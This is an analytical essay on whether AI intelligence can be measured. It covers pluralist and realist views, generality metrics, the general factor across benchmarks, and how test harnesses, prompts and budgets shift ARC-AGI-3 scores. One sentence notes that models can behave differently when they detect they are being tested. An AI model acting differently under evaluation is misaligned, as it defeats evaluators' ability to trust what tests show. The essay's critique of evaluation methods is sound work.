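Oldenburg and colleagues argue more generally against comparison. They reason that each system fits its own environment, so a fair comparison would have to account for that exact pairing, and the system could then be compared only with itself. This argument is too strong, because it would also rule out comparing two desert ants from different nests. It is least convincing for language models, because developers train them on similar text and sell them for the same jobs, and testers can give two of them identical tasks in identical setups.

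Much of an octopus's neural processing happens in its arms, so it is unclear whether the intelligence belongs to the brain, the whole animal or the animal in its surroundings. The same question applies to a language model when its harness stores its memories and carries out its actions. Realists say that the process counts, wherever its parts are. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that a score may describe the model and harness together, even though rankings usually list only the model.

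People can accept either view in part. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that someone can believe in one universal kind of intelligence and still test each field separately, because no good universal test exists.

### If every survivor is intelligent

If intelligence means whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature succeed in its environment, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues raise this problem with pluralism themselves, conceding that a "concept that applies to everything explains nothing".

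If intelligence comes in degrees, the word can be useful even if everything has some intelligence, just as "mass" is useful because some things have more of it than others. A pluralist can then compare intelligence within a single environment, where some ants find their way home more reliably than others, but cannot say whether a good ant is more intelligent than a mediocre crow.

Oldenburg and colleagues prefer to set aside the word "intelligence" and ask about more useful properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, how efficient it is given its environment, and how innovative it is compared with other agents. They call these properties relational because each holds only with respect to particular agents. This is sensible, but it gives up the most radical part of pluralism, because saying that one agent is more innovative than another means comparing them on a common scale.

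A score can be relative to a test setup, a judge and a set of tasks without being arbitrary. Velocity is relative too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone with the right instruments can check them. Even when a score depends on an audience's reactions, those reactions can be counted.

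Pluralists could point out that no rule converts scores between test setups the way velocities can be converted between frames of reference. Someone who knows the speed of the train can convert every passenger's velocity by adding the same 100 km/h, so the fastest walker in the carriage is the fastest in both frames. If better tools added 10 points to every model's score, conversion would be just as easy and the ranking would stay the same. If they added 25 points to one model's score and 2 to another's, the ranking could change. Testers can find out how scores change only by running the models again in the new setup.

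### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), who also set out realism and pluralism, argue that evaluators should ask how generally and reliably a model performs instead of how intelligent it is. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that models should be good at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that a real property called intelligence produces the results. They think only the first is needed.

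Part of their evidence is that models' results on ARC-AGI differ from those on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that different benchmarks usually rank models fairly similarly, although any two benchmarks can still disagree. Their better argument is that similar tasks require some of the same abilities, so scores could rise together even if no single capacity explains them all.

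They define generality as a model's expected score on a task drawn from an environment *Q*:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

*f<sub>M</sub>(t)* is the score of model *M* on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the probability of each task coming up. The formula doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model, so the same scores would give the same average whether or not a hidden intelligence produced them.

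But someone has to choose the task distribution *Q*. Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", which leaves open what the sample should represent. A hospital and a games studio would choose different tasks. Calling the result generality rather than intelligence is more modest and makes its dependence on the choice of tasks easier to see, but doesn't remove that dependence.

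Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, since one model might fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails some easy ones. They therefore adapt a second measure from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. If *ψ<sub>M</sub>(h)* is the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and *h̄<sub>M</sub>* is the average difficulty weighted by success, then

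$$\Gamma_M=\frac{1}{S_M},\quad\text{where}\quad S_M=\sqrt{\int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h-\bar h_M)^2\,dh}$$

*S<sub>M</sub>* measures how widely the model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty, and *Γ<sub>M</sub>* is the model's generality. The idea is that a general system succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it, whereas a specialist's successes are scattered.

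On its own, this measure can give absurd results. A system that solves every task up to difficulty *H* and none beyond has an *S*² of *H*³/12, so its generality is about 3.46 if *H* is 1 and about 0.43 if *H* is 4. The system with the higher *H* can do everything the other can and much more, yet its generality is one-eighth as high. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can manage.

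Finally, Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem in support of testing on many tasks. With *n* tasks and *m* examples of each, it states, the error in estimating average performance over *Q* shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). This does not follow from an earlier step in their proof, which gives a weaker result where one error shrinks as 1/√*m* and another as 1/√*n*. The difference matters when a benchmark has many questions of only a few kinds. With four tasks and 10,000 examples of each, the error would be around 0.005 by the theorem, leaving out constants, but the error from sampling only four tasks is around 0.5, and more questions of the same four kinds would not reduce it.

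## Whether the general factor is a property of the models

Realists and pluralists both accept that a model which does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. They disagree about why. Realists think models have one underlying ability, in different amounts, and that it moves all their scores together. Other causes could produce the same correlations:

- Developers may improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them.
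- Developers train on overlapping collections of text, so a model that has absorbed more of this text may do better on every subject it covers.
- Newer models may be better at everything than older ones.
- Benchmark makers may keep choosing tasks that need the same skills.

Several of these could be true at once. The answer matters to anyone who wants to use a general score to predict how well a model will do work that nobody has tested. If one ability accounts for all the results, the score should predict performance on that work too.

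### Correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, an English psychologist, argued in 1916 that Spearman's correlations could arise without a general ability. In his sampling theory, every test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated skills, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are six unrelated skills that vary equally between test-takers, and the score on each test is the sum of four of them:

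| Test | Skills it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

Any two of these tests share two of their four skills, so they correlate at 0.5. The first principal component therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance, by the earlier formula for equal correlations. No skill appears in all three tests, yet someone who saw only the scores would find a positive manifold and a large general component.

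Spearman's check on the products of correlations cannot rule this out. If four tests sample 81, 64, 49 and 36 of 100 unrelated skills at random, the first two share 51.84 skills on average, and dividing that by √(81 × 64) gives a correlation of 0.72. The last two correlate at 0.42. These are the same correlations as in the earlier example, where the four tests shared only *g*. A test that samples a proportion *p* of the skills correlates with the others as if it had a loading of √*p* on a general factor.

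Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity that causes it. According to Thomson's theory, the pattern exists but the capacity does not.

His account fits language models rather well. A model trained on more text learns more facts and procedures, and each benchmark uses some of them. A general score would still predict results on new tests that draw on the same pool of skills, but it would be a poor predictor of performance on tasks that need other skills.

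### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark results. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability or fail to. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers demand it.

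Both have precedents. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of web text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

In the deep world, training a model to code better should also improve its work in law or medicine, including on tasks that no developer has thought of. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Models could still improve at nearly everything, but only while developers can afford the data and computing power.

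Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the ECI to look for evidence of either possibility. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks. The second was only borderline larger than the components of random data, and the rest looked like noise.

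The second component has positive weights on tests in which models carry out tasks on a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague of the analyst saw these weights and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI treats this "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The pattern is also consistent with Spearman's view, which allowed for special abilities alongside a general one.

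There is better evidence for a second dimension. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and predicted those from the rest. They predicted most accurately with two factors, and their final method had a typical error of 4.6 points. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports up to three components larger than chance would produce, though the largest accounts for almost 70% of the variance.

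Four of the five models that scored highest on Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second factor were also Claude models. Competition mathematics was again at the opposite end, but so were agentic web search tasks, whereas Epoch AI had found other agent tasks at the Claude end. The two studies seem to have found a similar difference between developers, but "good at agent tasks" is probably the wrong description of it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest it could reflect how much a model was trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses.

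### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can change how prepared a model is for a benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on practice examples for that benchmark, using the same examples for every model. This required 1,464 separately trained versions.

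They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models two benchmarks rank in the same order. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 86% of the variance after the extra training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two sets of mathematics problems, using a method that needs no such training data.

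This result gives both sides some support. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from what developers happened to train their models on, as the contingent view would suggest. But the common factor grew once the researchers prepared the models equally, which is easier to explain in the deep world.

However, the difference between the equally prepared models may simply be size. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 14 billion, and a bigger model usually learns more from the same examples, whatever the subject. Within a single family of models, where size is often the main difference, the first component reached 93%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

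Model size can raise scores on every benchmark, even though size is not itself an ability. A larger model might have more of a single general capacity, or it might only have more of Thomson's separate skills. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The models it tested are also small by current standards, and most of its benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which are very different from a week of office work.

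### The rise and fall of G

The models also differ in age, which could affect every score. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common for reliable comparisons, and all 28 correlations between them were positive. For the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

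To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, and every correlation among the five benchmarks stayed positive. So the general improvement in models over time explains some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it. The correction doesn't remove differences in model size, because developers often release large and small models at about the same time.

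The title of the paper comes from a second analysis, which splits the models by release date and uses four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked while every developer took the same approach of training larger models on more data. It then declined as they began to specialize, especially after reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

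The fall to 64% should carry almost no weight, because the last group has only four models. With so few models, scores correlate by chance. If the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Even with seven models, Krakauer's shuffled data gave 64% or more one time in twenty. He acknowledges that the last group is too small for a statistical test.

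The earlier decline is more credible. On the set of five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. The second period lasted thirteen months and the third six, so general progress had more time to inflate the earlier figure, although Krakauer argues that both periods were too short for progress to explain the decline. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences.

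He also subtracts the general component from the scores. Most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one area, such as knowledge, at the expense of another, such as code. But the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. With two equally weighted benchmarks, subtracting each model's average leaves one score as far above zero as the other is below it, so the remainders always correlate at −1. With five benchmarks of equal weight and similar leftover variance, the average correlation is −0.25, almost the same as his −0.24.

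The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and grade-school word problems and short programming tasks, which correlated at 0.53. The tests in each pair probably share narrower skills, as the pairs of language and mathematics tests did in Ilić and Gignac's data.

### How much depends on the benchmarks

If the general factor were a fixed property of models, studies using different benchmarks should find it to be about the same size. The results of three 2026 studies differ widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers widely used general benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity tasks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 benchmarks for agents, analysed both individually and in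 five groups by type of work.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | 75% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 55% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 162–169 | 9–28 single agent benchmarks | 25–34% |

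Some of this range reflects the choice of models, since a sample that mixes very weak and very strong models will have a large first component. In the cybersecurity study, the ten models ranked differently even on similar tasks, despite the 95% figure.

Filling in missing scores can also distort the results. Krsteski and colleagues replaced each missing score with the benchmark's average. If each benchmark has results for a random half of the models, this method halves every correlation, so a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Their figures of 25–34% are therefore probably too low. Epoch AI's method of copying scores from similar models could have the opposite effect.

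The ranking of models is more stable than the size of the factor. Krsteski and colleagues fitted a single ability scale to their own data, and its rank correlation with the ECI was 0.84 across the 74 models on both scales. This makes it less likely that the general factor comes from one unusual choice of benchmarks, although the comparison again includes models of very different strength.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used models' answers to individual questions, which most studies lack. They compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The best had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure with only the separate factors predicted held-out answers almost as well but did not account for the correlations between benchmarks. A general factor alone predicted the answers worse than either.

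Even 4,000 models are less evidence than they seem because many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models, as Hardy and colleagues warn.

### Adding people to the scale

A general factor also depends on who takes the tests. Most people get nearly everything right on some visual puzzles but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions outside their own field. For many models, the reverse is true. In one set of human results, three volunteers scored 99.9% on VPCT, a simple visual physics test. Highly educated people without the relevant training scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, while the best model in the same data scored 94.6%.

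The ECI cannot reproduce this, because it gives each test-taker only one ability. If it ranks a person above a model on the puzzles, it must also rank the person above the model on the science questions.

A four-axis extension of the ECI, written up in late August 2026, scores every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for these abilities, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Its makers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (mainly older question-answering tests). They included nine levels of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts.

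They compared the two versions by how probable each made scores that were not used to fit it. The four-axis version led by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, on a logarithmic scale where each point of lead multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Only about 50 of the scores came from people, so the models probably account for much of this gain. But the comparison does not show how many axes are needed for models alone.

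The four axes are also less certain than that lead suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of axes. The analysis needed two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new release in a family of models is usually better than the last.

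All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four still placed the human levels differently from the other six. The best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in the majority solution but not in the other, and both solutions fit the scores equally well.

The general factor describes how a particular group of test-takers differ on a particular group of tests. These results make it hard to treat the factor as something each model has on its own, like its number of parameters. Today's language models have similar designs and training text, and a single number describes the differences between them fairly well. People differ from models in other ways, so adding them to the group changes the factors.

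### A benchmark nobody has trained for

Epoch AI proposes a test of the two worlds: find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model has trained on it, and see whether the results correlate with general capability. The possible causes of the general factor lead to different predictions:

| Main cause of the general factor | Expected result on the new benchmark |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | It ranks models much as other benchmarks do, even models of the same age and size |
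| Separate abilities that developers improve together | It has little relation to the general score |
| Shared training text | It is related to the general score only if the text happens to cover the skill |
| Newer models being better at everything | It is related across years, but not among models released in the same month |
| Similar benchmarks | The relation gets weaker as the tasks become less like existing ones |

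Haznitrama and colleagues ran something like a small version of this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the models' combined score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but the correlation was only 0.09 for the patterns shown as images.

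Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about that contrast, since a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The image test may also have measured image perception more than reasoning, since the models did worse with images on all three tests. None of the tests is truly unusual, either. Psychologists have used pattern puzzles and card sorting for decades, and descriptions of both are easy to find online.

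Making a better test is hard because developers rarely reveal what they trained on, so outsiders cannot be sure what is new to a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make surprising failures seem more common than they are. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing the models in advance and publishing the results whatever they are. They would need dozens of models of similar age and size.

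A developer could train one copy of a model on a new task and leave another copy unchanged. If the trained copy also improved on unrelated benchmarks, that would be evidence that the general factor is a property of the models. If it improved only on the new task, each ability probably needs its own training.

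## How scores change with the test setup

Studies of the general factor start from a table with one score for each model on each benchmark. But a model can have several scores on the same benchmark. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, has scored 13%, 38% and 95%. The testers changed the setup around the model between these runs, without retraining it.

### Games without instructions

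ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal, and has to find out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning.

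The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline, so a player who wins every game but takes many unnecessary actions scores lower. People can solve all the games, but the baseline is demanding, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

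Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 others, which it calls semi-private because testing a model requires sending them to its developer's servers. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its testing policy and expects lower scores on them.

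Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model ARC Prize tested scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

### What the model could remember

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of what had looked like poor reasoning on the benchmark to the harness. For an earlier analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find where they went wrong. This prompted OpenAI to examine some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, where it found the same apparent slowness, with the model dwelling on each action and making no progress.

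The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes. If it worked out at move 40 that a red key opens only red doors but didn't put this in a note, it would have to work it out again at move 41. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in long games the model lost its early moves as well.

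OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from step to step. The other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this result was above the 30.2% that had just given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the record. It did not show which model was better, because Opus 5 had played the semi-private games on the official harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that there was only time to test it at "High" reasoning effort, which is below the maximum.

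In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own way of managing memory, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

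| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because the model solved the games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. The adapter also saved money. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter runs used 49% less text and were about 3.7 times as fast in the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved on both harnesses.

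Many news reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra used the adapter for that score, while Sol used the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement over Sol, but the other 37 points came with the change of harness.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wanted a test harness that favoured no developer. A generic harness makes models easier to compare and, according to OpenAI's account of ARC Prize's thinking, makes their shortcomings more visible. ARC Prize also leaves out tools such as code execution by default, because it thinks testers should have to declare any help a model receives.

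OpenAI argues that deleting its models' reasoning makes a test a poor guide to what customers will get, because nobody uses the models that way. It trains them to keep their reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since its post ends by recommending the programming interface it sells, but the argument is sound for anyone choosing a product.

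An interface can also favor some models over others even when every model uses it. When the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that has learned to rely on that reasoning will lose much more performance than one that writes good notes. The standard harness therefore partly tests skill at deciding what to write down, and it is debatable whether that skill belongs in a test of learning unfamiliar games.

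According to The Decoder, Chollet acknowledges "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but finds this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and promises to label them. But its overview page, *Results*, gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness, so GPT-6.2's 100% appears in the same column as Claude Opus 5's 30.16%.

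### When the order changes

Provider adapters have helped some recent models much more than others, and the top two change places between the harnesses. The standard scores here come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

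(The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Fable's standard score as 79% in November, which would leave the order the same. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's overview page. It is far too high for the standard harness, so it presumably comes from an adapter.)

Fable leads Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapters. In statistical terms, the main effect of the harness is its average effect across the models, here a gain of 31.3 points, and an interaction is a departure from that average. Gemini gained 16.4 points more than the average and Fable 14.8 points less.

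Some of this interaction arises because the scale stops at 100%. An average gain would have taken Fable to 112.5%, so it had to gain less. A ceiling can erase a lead but cannot reverse it, so the reversal between Fable and Astra needs another explanation, possibly chance. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by 1.5 points across effort levels in no sensible order. The 2.3-point gap at the top may therefore be mostly noise. It is safest to say that Fable had a clear lead in only one of the two setups.

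Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, offers a way to measure how much such things matter. They were concerned with problems like marking essays, where a pupil's result depends on the pupil, on how strict the examiner is, and on how that examiner reacts to that pupil's style. With models in place of pupils and setups in place of examiners, each score has four parts:

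$$X_{ms}=\mu+a_m+b_s+c_{ms}$$

*μ* is the average of all the scores, *a<sub>m</sub>* is how far model *m*'s average is above or below *μ*, *b<sub>s</sub>* is how far setup *s*'s average is above or below *μ*, and *c<sub>ms</sub>* is the interaction. In the table, *μ* is 82.8. Gemini's average is 9.1 points lower and the standard harness's average is 15.7 points lower, so without an interaction Gemini would have scored 58.0% on the standard harness. It scored 49.8%, so the interaction is −8.2. With only one run per combination, the interaction also includes any luck.

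The next step is to estimate how much each part varies. By the usual formulas, the variance in the table is about 449 for setups, 123 for interactions and 5 for models. The figure for models is so small because their averages differ hardly more than interactions of this size would produce by themselves. Someone who wants to rank the models can ignore the variance between setups, which affects all of them equally, but not the interactions. The reliability of a ranking based on the average of *n* setups is

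$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/n}$$

This runs from 0 to 1. For the three models it is about 0.04 with one setup and would be only about 0.15 with four. If the variance had been 400 between models and 100 for interactions, it would have been 0.8 with one setup.

Three models and two setups are far too few for a serious estimate. The models are also three of the best in the world, and adding weak ones would increase the variance between models and therefore the reliability. The theory also assumes that the setups are a sample of those one cares about and that each setup is the same for every model, but a provider adapter is different software for each developer. Still, the calculation shows that readers cannot tell whether a ranking would stay the same in a different harness unless the benchmark maker publishes results for many models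 in several setups, with repeated runs.

### Wording, effort and money

Changes much smaller than a new harness can also affect scores. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied details of a prompt's format that should not matter, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. They also found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another, so testing every model with the same arbitrary format can favour some of them by accident.

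Models have become much better at following instructions since then, but wording still matters. In 2025, researchers at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same graduate-level science questions many times. Phrasing the request politely made a correct answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others, but had little effect on the total score.

In 2026, ARC Prize found that GPT and Gemini models responded differently from other models to the standard instructions for its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It reworded the instructions to invite notes explicitly and to make clear that the last action a model mentioned would be the one carried out. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced that it would not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would cost an estimated $40,000. The older and newer scores therefore come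 from different prompts. Every score at that time was about 1.5% or lower, so the difference in prompts can hardly have changed anyone's view of the models, but a similar change today could matter.

Testers also have to choose a reasoning effort setting, and its effect can depend on the harness. Going from medium to maximum effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 24 points on the standard harness and by 0.2 points with the adapter. Constantin notes that with the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even when the testers set reasoning effort to "none". Two testers who each used only one of these setups would reach opposite conclusions about how much effort matters on this benchmark.

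Spending limits also affect scores. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's policy still limits each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but all eight GPT-6 Astra runs in the table cost more than that.

If ARC Prize had enforced the $10,000 spending limit, the comparison between harnesses would have changed. Assuming costs were spread evenly over the games, that amount would have paid for about 58% of the games at maximum effort with the adapter, but only 38% on the standard harness. A spending limit rewards efficiency, which may be what a buyer wants, but it also makes a score depend on the developer's prices, which can change without any change in the model.

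Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a setup that copies normal use may not show how they normally behave.

### What a failure shows

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who knows a language well can still lose track of a long sentence when tired. Labov relied on this distinction when he argued that Leon's silence did not show that the boy lacked language.

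In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between ability and test performance to AI. When a machine fails where a person succeeds, it may lack the ability, or something superficial about the test may have stopped it from showing the ability. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers try to remove such obstacles for both humans and machines before drawing conclusions about what either can do.

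Changing the test setup can reverse a comparison between models and people. One study found that language models did worse than people at making verbs agree with subjects many words earlier, in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had been given only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in a large model's prompt, it did better than the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. He also reanalysed the human results and found signs that people had not managed the hardest sentences at first either.

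ARC-AGI-3 had a similar imbalance. ARC Prize aims to test people and AI systems using the same procedure. But a person at move 50 remembers what she concluded at move 10, while the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier conclusions unless they were in its notes. Keeping the reasoning made the comparison with people fairer in this respect.

GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% accurately measured its performance on that harness, but it was weak evidence that the model could not learn a simple game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its memory intact, which was still below the average human tester, so the setup may not explain all of its remaining failures.

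### How much of the work the harness does

High scores can also mislead, because the harness may have supplied some of the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games using Schema, a harness that Zeng and colleagues built. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the same harness reached 99%.

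An adapter that only returns a model's own earlier thoughts gives it no instructions on how to play. Schema gives more help, because its designers worked out a good method and made the model follow it. Finding that method might be counted as part of the task. If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet defines it, a model that thinks of testing a written theory of the game deserves more credit than one whose harness requires it. But the model still has to discover each game's rules, which Schema does not contain.

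The way Zeng and colleagues calculated their totals is also a problem. They ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more effort, and kept the higher score for each game. A game that scored 60 and then 50, for example, still counted as 60. Reruns could therefore raise the total but never lower it, and choosing which games to rerun required knowing the scores before the test was over.

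Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%, scored 99.95% with the company's open-source toolkit for building agents. This was presumably on the public games, since outsiders do not have the others. The company concludes that this shows "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness". That would be right if the harness only helped the model use abilities it already had. If the harness contributed a method or tools of its own, some of the intelligence was its designers'. The two scores are compatible with either explanation. ARC Prize also cautions that testing a model in a harness with tools measures the model and the tools together.

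Testing different models in the same harness would help show how much of a score depends on the model. If a weak model did almost as well as a strong one, most of the score would probably come from the harness, but if the gap stayed large, the model would still matter a great deal. ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which required programs to run on limited hardware without internet access, provides something close to the weak-model half of this experiment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that had to be compressed to run on a single graphics card. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's official score on the standard harness.

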